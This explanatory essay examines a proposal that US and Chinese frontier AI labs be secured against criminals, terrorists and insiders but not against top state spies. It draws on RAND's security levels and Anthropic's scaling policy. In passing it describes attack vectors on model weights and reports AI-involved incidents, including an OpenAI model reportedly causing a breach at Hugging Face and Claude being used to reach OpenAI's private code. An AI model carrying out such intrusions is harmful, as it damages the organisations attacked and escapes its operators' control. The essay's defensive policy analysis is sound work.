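# Securing frontier AI labs against criminals and terrorists but not against top state spies

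## What would it mean to protect an AI lab against criminals but not against spies?

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the leading ones are in the United States and China. A trained model is a set of files, so anyone who copies the files has the model. Labs and governments have to decide how capable a thief their defences should stop. A crime syndicate might spend a million dollars on a break-in, while a leading intelligence service can spend a thousand times as much, so stopping the syndicate requires far weaker defences.

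An agreement between the United States and China could make use of that difference. Each government would require its country's labs to be secure enough to defeat organised criminals, terrorist groups and disloyal employees, but neither would expect these defences to keep out the other's best spies. This requirement would be a security floor, which labs could choose to exceed. Both states would be safer from thieves who don't work for a government, and each would keep some ability to spy on the other's labs.

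### What a thief gets

Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs are good. The final numbers, called the model weights, hold the model's abilities. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused a security study on weights because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that go into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only computing power to run the model and its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. RAND's researchers put the cost of running the model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

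A lab that sells access to a model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse, block requests and close accounts. It can do none of this with a stolen copy. The lab can also train the model to refuse some requests, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes the danger that an adversary who holds the weights could remove these refusals and pass on an unrestricted version. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a thief would also lack the reputational, legal and commercial reasons for caution that a company has.

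Labs have other secrets, such as training methods and design techniques. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), contrasts these with weights. A stolen weight file gives its holder "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a stolen training method is worth little without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Some cheap techniques for improving published models are an exception. On the whole, though, weights are the secret most useful to a group that could not have trained a frontier model itself.

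Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. These open-weight models fall outside the proposal, since there is nothing left to steal.

### Why it matters who holds the copy

If a terrorist group obtained a model able to help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack, both governments would be in danger, whichever country's lab had lost the weights. Neither an epidemic nor a self-spreading computer program reliably stays within the country it was meant to attack. The group could also put the weights online, and nobody could undo the release.

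Suppose Chinese intelligence copied the weights of an American model, or American intelligence copied those of a Chinese one. The thief would be a state with advanced models of its own, a territory and population that others can retaliate against, and good reason to keep the weights away from terrorists. The theft would mainly shift the balance between the two countries, with the victim losing part of its lead to the thief.

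*AI Security Priorities* notes that theft by a key adversary could wipe out years of technological advantage and worsen the race between countries. A more hurried race is bad for both sides. A state could also use a stolen model against the lab it came from, or lose its copy to someone less careful. The case for tolerating state theft therefore depends on the state being reasonably careful with what it steals.

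### RAND's scale of attackers

"Criminals" and "spies" are loose categories, and a rich criminal group may be more capable than a poor country's intelligence service. RAND's researchers therefore classified operations instead of actors. Their scale of operational capacity (OC) has five levels, each with a limit on the people, time and money behind a single operation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reuse the scale unchanged.

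| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional security expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access to the target | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack indiscriminately |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person with broad security skills, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, but no access to the target | Individual professionals; capable groups on untargeted or low-priority jobs |
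| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, but no access to the target; insiders have much less money and skill, but significant access | Well-known criminal hacking groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people with experience in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and the interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
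| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access developed over decades, plus the state resources of OC4 | The handful of operations that the most capable states prioritise most |

The levels' titles are only illustrative, so where a title conflicts with its definition, the definition applies. Each level includes the abilities of those below it. The levels are points on a continuum, so an operation can fall between two of them.

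An OC5 team has a hundred times as many people as an OC3 team and a thousand times the budget. It also has a head start, because an OC3 syndicate begins outside the lab with no access, while an OC5 team uses access that its intelligence service has spent decades building and may already have a foothold in the networks or companies around the lab.

OC3 is unusual among the five levels because it groups criminal gangs with lone unhappy researchers. RAND explains that robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, although the measures only partly overlap. The proposal's lower level of protection therefore has to deal with people who already have a badge and a password.

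### The matching levels of protection

For each level of attack RAND defined a security level (SL) to match:

- SL1 can likely stop amateur attempts.
- SL2 can likely stop most opportunistic attacks by professionals.
- SL3 can likely stop crime syndicates and insiders.
- SL4 can likely stop most standard operations by the leading state agencies.
- SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of those agencies' top-priority operations.

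RAND words its claim for SL5, the highest security level, more cautiously than its claims for lower levels. A lab that met every SL5 requirement would greatly disrupt how its staff work and still have only a plausible claim to be safe from the best-resourced attackers.

In these terms, the proposal is an agreement on SL3, the lower tier, which protects against insiders and against criminals, terrorists, companies and individuals who are not working for a government. SL5 is the upper tier, and SL4 lies between the two. An SL3 floor leaves labs open to a rival's few most ambitious operations and also to OC4 operations. The top cyber nations can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Two governments that wanted to stop routine espionage and tolerate only the most ambitious operations would have to agree on SL4.

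The word "likely" applies to one operation at a time, so a lower tier that holds against one syndicate may not hold against twenty. If a lab's defences stop nine out of ten attacks of a given strength, and the attacks are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attacks succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent. RAND similarly cautions, in its estimates of what attackers can do, that many attempts add up to a higher chance that one succeeds.

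### Four terms from security and espionage

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways to get closer to a model's weights. They range from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and a real operation usually combines several. Three ideas from that list come up often in arguments about the two tiers, and a fourth comes from intelligence work.

A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about and so has not fixed. It is like a defect in a popular front-door lock that only one burglar has noticed. The burglar can get into every house with that lock, and the owners have no reason to change it.

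An insider is someone who misuses legitimate access, alone or for somebody else. For example, a payroll clerk who copies the salary file on the last day of work is an insider. Locks on the building wouldn't prevent this, because the clerk is allowed inside.

In a supply-chain attack, the attacker reaches the target through one of its suppliers. For example, a thief who steals an office-cleaning firm's keys can enter the offices of all its clients. An AI lab's suppliers might include a cloud provider, an equipment maker or the volunteers who write free software it uses.

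Intelligence equities are what a spy service would lose if a target became more secure. For example, a service might read a foreign ministry's email through an undisclosed flaw in the mail program. If the maker repairs the flaw, the service loses that source and may lose others, since other ministries probably use the same program. Secret accesses, hacking tools and recruited informants are also equities. They give a government a reason to be wary of very good security, even when it would like its own labs to have it.

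### Known thefts and leaks

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND did count at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cited the spread of a Meta language model online in 2023 and a leak that the chief executive of Mistral, a French AI company, confirmed in January 2024.

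The absence of known thefts is weaker evidence about spies than about criminals. Criminals who sell a stolen model, publish it or demand a ransom for it reveal the theft, while a state that wants to study a rival's model has good reason to hide it. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about never became public.

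None of the best-known incidents of 2026 is a confirmed theft of weights either, though several came close to a lab's secrets. In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). That month, OpenAI said one of its models had caused a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). In September, researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during security testing (International Business Times, *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI*, 2026). This was a test that reached code rather than weights, but it was carried out by a private firm with a commercial AI model.

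Also in September, three US security agencies accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The alleged method, distillation, involves no break-in. The copier collects a model's outputs and trains a different model on them (Townsend, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, 2026). RAND includes distillation among its attack vectors, but guarding the weights does not prevent it because they never leave the lab. Two countries could therefore both meet an SL3 floor and still be in dispute over distillation.

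A case at OpenAI illustrates the insider problem. On September 30, the company's security staff found a hidden recorder in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research and dealings with government. On October 9, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting it. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the engineer allegedly entered the same room again on October 5. OpenAI said it had no indications that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, though the investigation was still under way. A court later ordered his detention, and prosecutors disclosed contacts with a Saudi royal, according to *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Detained in Spy Device Case as Saudi Royal Contacts Emerge* (The Hacker News, 2026).

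These are allegations, and it is unclear what the engineer meant to do with any recordings. That uncertainty shows how hard it can be to separate criminals from spies. An employee acting alone belongs in OC3, which the lower tier should stop, but one working for a foreign service could have the resources of OC4 or OC5. A security team that finds a recorder behind a television cannot tell at once which of the two it is dealing with.

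The proposal therefore depends on whether cooperation can stop at the lower tier, with labs in both countries closed to criminals but still open to the other side's spies. It also depends on whether cooperation would stay at that tier, given that both kinds of attacker can bribe the same employee, a state's hacking tools can leak, and stronger AI may give a ten-person gang abilities that once required an intelligence service.

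## How far apart are the two levels of protection?

A well-run company can reach SL3 by applying familiar corporate security very strictly. SL5 requires it to isolate the weights from the outside world, distrust most of the equipment it buys and accept slower work. The gap looks smaller in a list of attack methods, because criminals and spies share many methods and differ mainly in how well they use them.

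### What each level requires

RAND drew up a benchmark for each security level, a list of the minimum measures it would expect at that level. Each benchmark includes all the measures from the levels below it. The table shows the main additions at the three highest levels.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage of the weights | Central, restricted storage on dedicated devices | Isolated storage, with hardware limits on how fast data can leave | A completely isolated network, except for production use |
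| Access to the weights | Only through software that makes copying difficult; more than one person approves sensitive actions | Special-purpose hardware on every external interface | Supervision of everyone with access; strict limits on outside connections |
| Trusted hardware | Security-minded purchasing | Confidential computing where available; audits of the code inside devices | Mathematical verification of key components; hardware only from the lab itself or an extremely reliable source |
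| Buildings | Constant guards or locks; sweeps for intruders and hidden devices | More guards; no personal devices near the weights; basic protection against eavesdropping | Still more guards; routine device inspections; advanced protection against signals that leak from equipment |
| Monitoring | Manual review of sensitive actions; automatic alerts for unusual ones | Enforced time for review; hardware protection for the logs | No major addition |
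| Security staff | Experience with advanced hacking groups; elite outside testers | Ability to find zero-days; experience with intelligence agencies | Active search for crucial flaws; personal protection for executives and key staff |
| Closest US government standard | Rules for contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information | The strictest level for unclassified government cloud services | Protection equivalent to that for Top Secret compartmented intelligence |
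| Independent security layers | Two | Four | Eight |

Most people who work with a model never need to read the weight file. At SL3, they reach the weights only through a software interface, such as a program that returns the model's answer to a question. The program offers no simple way to copy the file. It also contains as little code as possible, since every extra feature might contain a flaw. The main theme of SL3 is reducing the number of places an attacker could try.

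At SL4, RAND assumes that software will fail, since an OC4 team may hold many zero-days. It therefore wants the most critical rules built into hardware, such as a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes of storage. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think-tank study that drew on 21 experts, points out that nobody could memorise a file of that size and that a thief would struggle to move it unnoticed. With a limit of 10 kilobytes a second, stealing one terabyte would take more than three years.

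The same limit would restrict honest users. Ten kilobytes is roughly 2,500 tokens of text, so ten kilobytes a second would let perhaps fifty people chat with the model at once. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Hardware also has to protect the weights while the model is running. Encryption protects them in storage and in transit, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them, and someone who controls the computer might read them then. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the next strategic step for weight security, though in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for routine use.

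At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running. If a critical system on the isolated network breaks down, engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to find the fault. If the lab loses a decryption key, it has no back-up way to recover it, because a spy could use that too.

The number of independent layers doubles at each step. Layers are independent if no single failure defeats more than one of them. As an invented example, suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of getting through each layer. The chance of getting through all of them is 25 percent with two layers, about 6 percent with four and 0.4 percent with eight. For a more skilled attacker with a 90 percent chance at each layer, the figures are 81, 66 and 43 percent. A lab therefore needs many more layers against a very skilled attacker, and adding them may still not be enough.

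### How RAND built the levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including six national security officials, eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. They also collected possible ways to steal model weights, and counted a method as an attack vector if they found evidence of real use, if most experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts reported cases that had never become public.

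The experts then rated how feasible each vector was at each level of operational capacity, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They commented on draft scores over several rounds and discussed them in workshops. Most experts gave views on only a minority of the vectors, so the final scores are a rough centre of opinion, not a calculated average. RAND disregarded opinions that contradicted the evidence, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not do something it had already done.

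RAND used these scores to set the benchmarks. A defence against an attack vector belongs in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that vector. If OC3 attackers score 2, for example, the defence belongs in SL3 or lower, even if OC5 attackers score 5. RAND then adjusted the lists of defences with further advice from the experts, partly so that if one defence failed, another would still hold.

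Each score estimates how likely a single operation is to carry out the attack successfully against an average technology company with basic defences, equivalent to SL1. If a method is designed solely to defeat a specific defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the company has that defence. The attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if several steps remain. The estimate also accounts for whether the attacker would accept the cost and risk.

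An attack with a high score could therefore still fail against a lab at SL3, which would have much better defences than the average company. The score is also based on the most capable actor at each level. This matters most at OC3, where one number covers gangs, terrorists and insiders. A method could count as feasible at OC3 because an employee with a key to the server room could use it, even if no outside gang could.

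### Eight attack vectors out of 38

RAND judged eight of the 38 attack vectors likely infeasible for OC1, OC2 and OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, which means that criminals, terrorists and insiders probably cannot use them but a leading state probably can. A lab that wants to stop only the weaker attackers can leave out defences against these eight vectors.

Non-state attackers could use at most the other 30 vectors. The true number would be lower if any vector scored 1 at every level, including OC5. It would also be lower for any single group, since OC3 combines an insider's abilities with a gang's.

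Eight probably underestimates what only states can do. RAND assumed that its experts didn't know about some attack vectors, particularly those of state-backed groups, and it collected many examples of states using new kinds of attack years or decades before anyone else discovered them. The estimates are firmer for the attackers that the lower tier has to stop, OC1 to OC3, because the experts agreed much more about their abilities than about those of OC4 and OC5 attackers.

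Because weaker attackers and spies may share so many attack vectors, a minimum of SL3 would obstruct spies too. When a lab blocks the simple version of a method that a gang would use, a foreign service also has to use better tools or try another route. The service could still use the eight vectors that weaker attackers cannot, and it would still be more skilled at using the rest.

### Why sharing a method does not mean equal skill

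Two attackers count as sharing a vector if both score above 1 on it, even if one is a gang that scores 2 and the other is a state that scores 5. RAND's list reflects one large difference in skill by separating the discovery of individual zero-days from direct access to zero-days at scale. But many other differences fall within a single entry. Bribery, for example, is one vector whether the briber has a few thousand dollars or a government budget.

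In RAND's example, an exploit for a flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. That is half of the largest OC3 budget but only 0.05 percent of the largest OC5 budget. A state may spend even less, because it often has such tools already and can use one against many targets. If Google fixes the flaw the next day, a gang with that OC3 budget has lost half its money, while the state can probably turn to another flaw.

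The difference grows when an operation needs several steps. A gang may be able to trick an employee into revealing a password but have no way past the next barrier. RAND notes that its scores for individual attack vectors leave out an attacker's ability to combine them creatively, although its experts considered this when they advised on the security levels.

### Two places to stop

An agreement that leaves room for spying could stop at SL3 or SL4, and the choice determines how much spying it leaves room for.

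A top cyber nation can run more than a hundred OC4 operations in a year. A hundred would cost at most $1 billion, which is also the maximum cost of a single OC5 operation. If labs were at SL3, the nation's intelligence service could therefore target several of them in a year as part of its ordinary work. If they were at SL4, stealing weights would usually require one of the handful of operations that the state prioritises most, which it could otherwise use to obtain other secrets. Some routine operations might still succeed, because SL4 is meant to stop most of them, not all.

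RAND expects SL4 to require significantly greater sacrifices of productivity, convenience and efficiency than SL3, and possibly changes to how data centres are set up. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a similar gap in protecting training methods and other technical know-how. They think a company could probably reach level 3 within a recognisable corporate structure, but levels 4 and 5 would reshape how it operates and might need support from the national security community.

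Two governments could also set different levels for different secrets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that protects its weights at level 4 and its technical know-how at level 2. A foreign service would struggle to steal a finished model from such a lab but could still learn how the lab builds its models. This would suit an agreement aimed mainly at terrorists, who could do little with a training method alone. It would be less reassuring to a government worried about losing its technological lead.

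### How much the experts disagreed

The security levels look more precise than the expert opinions behind them. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. For SL3, some wanted slightly more protection and others slightly less. Their views on SL4 and SL5 ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to believing that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

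Either extreme view would undermine the idea of two tiers. If SL3 measures stop everyone, an SL3 agreement would also end the spying that the two governments hoped to preserve. If nothing hinders an OC5 operation, labs give up no protection against it by stopping at a lower level, and money spent on SL5 is wasted unless it stops lesser attackers. The proposal makes most sense if SL3 stops gangs reliably and states only sometimes. RAND's levels reflect this middle position, but it is a compromise between experts that nobody has publicly tested against real intelligence services.

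Experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that a lab could not secure its weights without cutting the number sharply, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND suggests that well-designed interfaces would ease the disagreement by letting people use a model without being able to copy it.

The experts agreed more about which measures belonged at each level than about which ones contributed most to security. That would complicate negotiations between two governments that wanted a shorter list than the full SL3 benchmark, because they would have no settled view of which measures they could safely remove.

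### Whether a lab could reach SL5

RAND (2024) wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It had avoided measures that required novel research, but several items on the SL5 list still needed development. The hardest problem was protecting a model that customers use over the internet, because an attacker can start from the same connection. RAND suggested that the most advanced measures might take, for example, five years. Its urgent recommendations for labs included keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting access and hardening interfaces, and it thought most of these were feasible within about a year.

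Organised work on SL5 began soon afterwards with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025 that brings together security engineers from frontier labs, government specialists and data-centre companies. It wants labs to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft standard, was published in March 2026 and concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and specialised hardware.

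Under the draft, a lab would develop, train and internally use its most sensitive models on a network with no external connections. Inside that network, "weight enclaves" would hold the systems that work directly with the model weights. Each enclave would occupy a single building and run only code that the lab has tested and cryptographically signed. A physical limit on outgoing data would prevent theft of the weights even if other defences failed. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted storage devices.

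These rules could interfere with how labs train models. Spreading one training run across several sites requires sending large amounts of data between them, and Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible under the limit. They mention a speculative alternative in which couriers carry updates between sites every day. They are also unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a leading state, even with several encryption devices in a row. It is also unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help.

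The draft is designed for a lab that is close to automating its own AI research. Thiergart and colleagues argue that such a lab would get more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. It would then lose less by disconnecting from the internet. A lab that still depended on paying customers would have to keep some models outside the isolated network, at a lower level of protection.

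Confidential computing is now available in commercial products, but gaps remain. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor in the host computer for some of their protection. The makers of commercial systems also exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider, although a spy service might well attempt one. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations to extract data that none of them would reveal alone. A research design called Ascend-CC addresses part of the problem by removing the host processor from the components that the lab has to trust. New chip features take years to develop, so labs have to press manufacturers for them well in advance.

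The wider field still considers this hardware unfinished. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth among the most important areas for further work. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing and running weights, similar to a device RAND recommended in 2024, ranked eighth.

RAND's position changed most in August 2026, when *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concluded that builders could already construct SL5 facilities for running trained models with proven technologies. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes, devices that let information travel in only one direction. RAND recommends these facilities for national security work, emergency response and pilot projects. Limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make them unsuitable for general use.

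The 2024 judgement therefore no longer holds for a trained model in a purpose-built facility with few users, though it still fairly describes a model that millions of people use over the internet. Training a frontier model at SL5 falls between these cases because the task force has a draft design, but no lab has shown that it can train competitively under those conditions. MATS, a research training programme, reports that the task force's team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier labs.

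In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 study, estimates that building full-scale SL5 facilities would require tens of billions of dollars and the involvement of several government agencies. Nevo argues that no existing facility can both make full use of a frontier AI system and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operation. The essay proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them. The government would own the later full-scale facilities and operate them with private partners.

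The lower tier is much closer to what labs already have. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) estimated informally that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3. These are outside judgements, not audits, and they don't establish that any particular lab would withstand a determined gang or a disloyal engineer.

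An agreement would need a more exact standard than RAND's benchmarks, which RAND says are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. An inspector could not declare a lab compliant just by checking it against the SL3 list. Work on firmer standards is under way for both levels. In July 2026, NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, scheduled talks on the task force's SL5 standard and on a RAND standard for SL3 at a workshop on AI data-centre security. That month it also published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a draft study of the threats to these facilities and the gaps in their defences.

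## Have AI companies and regulators already drawn this line?

Since May 2025, Anthropic has protected its strongest models under a standard that covers criminals but not the most determined spies. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) calls this the ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Security Standard. The standard should stop criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, politically motivated hackers, corporate espionage teams, and employees who cannot get access to the systems that process the model weights. It should also stop state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques, such as sending the same malicious email to thousands of companies.

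Two kinds of outside attacker are out of scope: state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, for instance with a new attack method or a recruited insider, and about ten non-state actors that have state-level resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days.

The ASL-3 line is close to the one between RAND's OC3 and OC4, but it doesn't separate states from everyone else. ASL-3 covers an intelligence service's indiscriminate attacks but not those that single out Anthropic. The ten or so non-state groups it excludes would probably count as OC4 under RAND's definitions, though no government employs them openly. Two governments that promised each other protection against all non-state actors would therefore be promising more than ASL-3 requires. ASL-3 is also weaker than SL3 on insiders, since it excludes those with the best access.

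Meeting the standard still takes a lot of work. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 percent of its employees in security and related work, along with independent audits and tests by expert outside attackers. If it could not protect a model that required ASL-3, even with interim measures, it would delete the weights. Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, and warned that its first implementation would "almost certainly not be perfect".

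### Would a stolen model help a state?

Version 2.2 leaves out the strongest attackers on the grounds that further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This reason is a prediction about what the model can do, and does not depend on how hard states are to stop or on any wish to let governments spy.

Under Anthropic's policy, a model needed ASL-3 once it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme, which Anthropic expected to require a stricter standard, ASL-4. A model between the two thresholds could make an amateur group dangerous but would help a state's weapons scientists little, so it makes sense to guard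 against the amateurs first.

The argument holds only while models stay between the thresholds, and by 2026 Anthropic was less sure that they did. The company had reworded its trigger for novel weapons, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes. The old trigger was a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, and the new one is a model that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its models might give such attackers significant help but did not meet the new trigger. The change was defensible, because a model can be useful to a weapons team without replacing the specialist the team lacks. But a model that may significantly help a well-resourced team no longer fits the original claim that stronger attackers would gain nothing meaningful.

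Cyberattacks are a bigger difficulty. Version 2.2 had no security threshold for them and only promised continuing assessment. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes hackers who used Claude between December 2025 and August 2026, and argues that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. According to CyberScoop, one case was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. These attackers used the models through Anthropic's service, so the company could detect them and cut them off. It could not do that to a spy agency running a stolen copy. The cases don't measure how much more harm a state could do with the weights, but they make it hard to argue that the weights would "not meaningfully" increase the harm from hacking.

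Anthropic's own conduct supports the same conclusion. In April 2026 it began a company-wide security effort, partly because it considered its Mythos model "capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers" (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). This shows that Anthropic expected interest from attackers beyond ordinary criminals. It doesn't refute the original reason outright, because a state might want a model for commercial or scientific purposes and never use it to cause a catastrophe.

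In 2025, Anthropic's policy left out sophisticated insiders and states with new zero-day attacks because they would gain little. By August 2026, the company had added a more practical reason. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, notes that these attackers remain out of scope and that Anthropic believes no frontier developer, itself included, can stop them. Defenders of a lower-tier agreement can use the second reason more safely than the first, but it holds only until someone builds better defences.

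### From a commitment to a recommendation

In Version 2.2, Anthropic had promised more protection for later models. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress would need at least ASL-4 security, which "would protect against model-weight theft by state-level adversaries". If Anthropic lacked the required safeguards, it would restrict deployment and further training.

Anthropic dropped this structure in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy as version 3.0. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and was still the latest version in mid-November, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table lists the parts relevant to theft.

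| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Make theft by individuals and small teams unlikely to lead to catastrophe; take precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on specific threats | Security roughly at SL4, depending on the strongest plausible attackers |
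| Automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it | Ambitious security research; AI-assisted monitoring of all critical development work | Security roughly at SL4, so that even groups backed by leading states gain little from theft |

Anthropic will pursue the recommendations by setting an example and lobbying, but it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer pauses development to build better defences, less careful ones will continue and determine how fast AI advances. The careful developer would then lose its influence and its ability to do safety research, and the world might be no safer.

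Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI, accept that this problem is real. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive measures or a pause. They also point out that the old policy let the company relax its commitments if a competitor went ahead without equivalent protection. On balance, they prefer an honest recommendation to a promise that the company might not keep. They still think the change weakens future security commitments, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to do less.

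A few of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic has a model past the research threshold and clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match their overall protection, again delaying if necessary. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. A rival's security is especially hard to judge from outside, since companies have good reason to keep the details secret.

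The recommended level, SL4, may also be too low for its stated purpose. For models that speed up AI research, Anthropic wants a strong argument that stealing them won't help anyone cause a catastrophe, even users backed by top-tier states. But a model that could transform research would attract those states' top-priority operations, which SL4 is not meant to stop. A commenter on *The Checklist*, an essay about what succeeding at AI safety will involve, raised this objection to a similar plan for ASL-4. The objection is correct by RAND's definitions. SL4 is enough only if the leading states decide not to make the theft a top priority, or if something other than security restrains them.

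### The clause about a shared safety regime

Anthropic's policy describes one such restraint. In the row on automated research, it recommends security that could stop the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime would not need to "be treated as threats to each other's model weights". The row on novel weapons has a similar condition.

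The clause seems to be based on the idea that theft matters because of what the thief will do next. A developer under the same rules as the victim would have to guard the copy, restrict its use and show that it was safe, so the model would pass from one supervised owner to another. The theft would be unfair to the victim and might cost it a lot of money, but it would add much less to the risk of catastrophe than theft by someone not bound by those rules.

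This clause is closer to the proposal for a lower-tier agreement than anything else in a major lab's policy. If all American and Chinese developers belonged to a credible regime, and only criminals, terrorists and weak states remained outside, the clause would let the required security for the models Anthropic considers most dangerous fall from SL4 towards SL3.

An agreement on SL3 alone would not qualify, however, because the clause requires a regime that also enforces Anthropic's other recommendations, including limits on misuse, controls on employees up to the chief executive, and evidence that the models won't cause harm. Relaxing security is justified by assurance about what a rival would do with weights it had stolen, and a minimum standard for guarding weights doesn't provide that assurance.

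Such a regime would also leave out the likely thieves, because safety rules bind developers and the most capable attackers are intelligence services. A Chinese lab could follow every rule while a Chinese agency stole an American model and gave it to the military, and the same could happen in the other direction. For the clause to cover intelligence services, the governments would have to bind their own agencies as well as their companies.

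Even then, the strongest outsider might be another state. Russia and North Korea both have hackers who can do more than a typical crime syndicate, and neither would be a party to a US-China agreement. Under Anthropic's formula, labs would have to defend against them, which could keep the necessary security level near SL4 regardless of the agreement.

### After the research threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed in an amended filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold for AI research, which made the recommendations less hypothetical. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a company can meet this threshold in two ways. The first is that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is that it observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because AI is doing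 much of the research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Anthropic relied on the second test, basing its determination on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. Other evidence suggests the call had been close for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), an outside evaluation based on confidential data, found it plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed the line. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not, as Zinner also reports.

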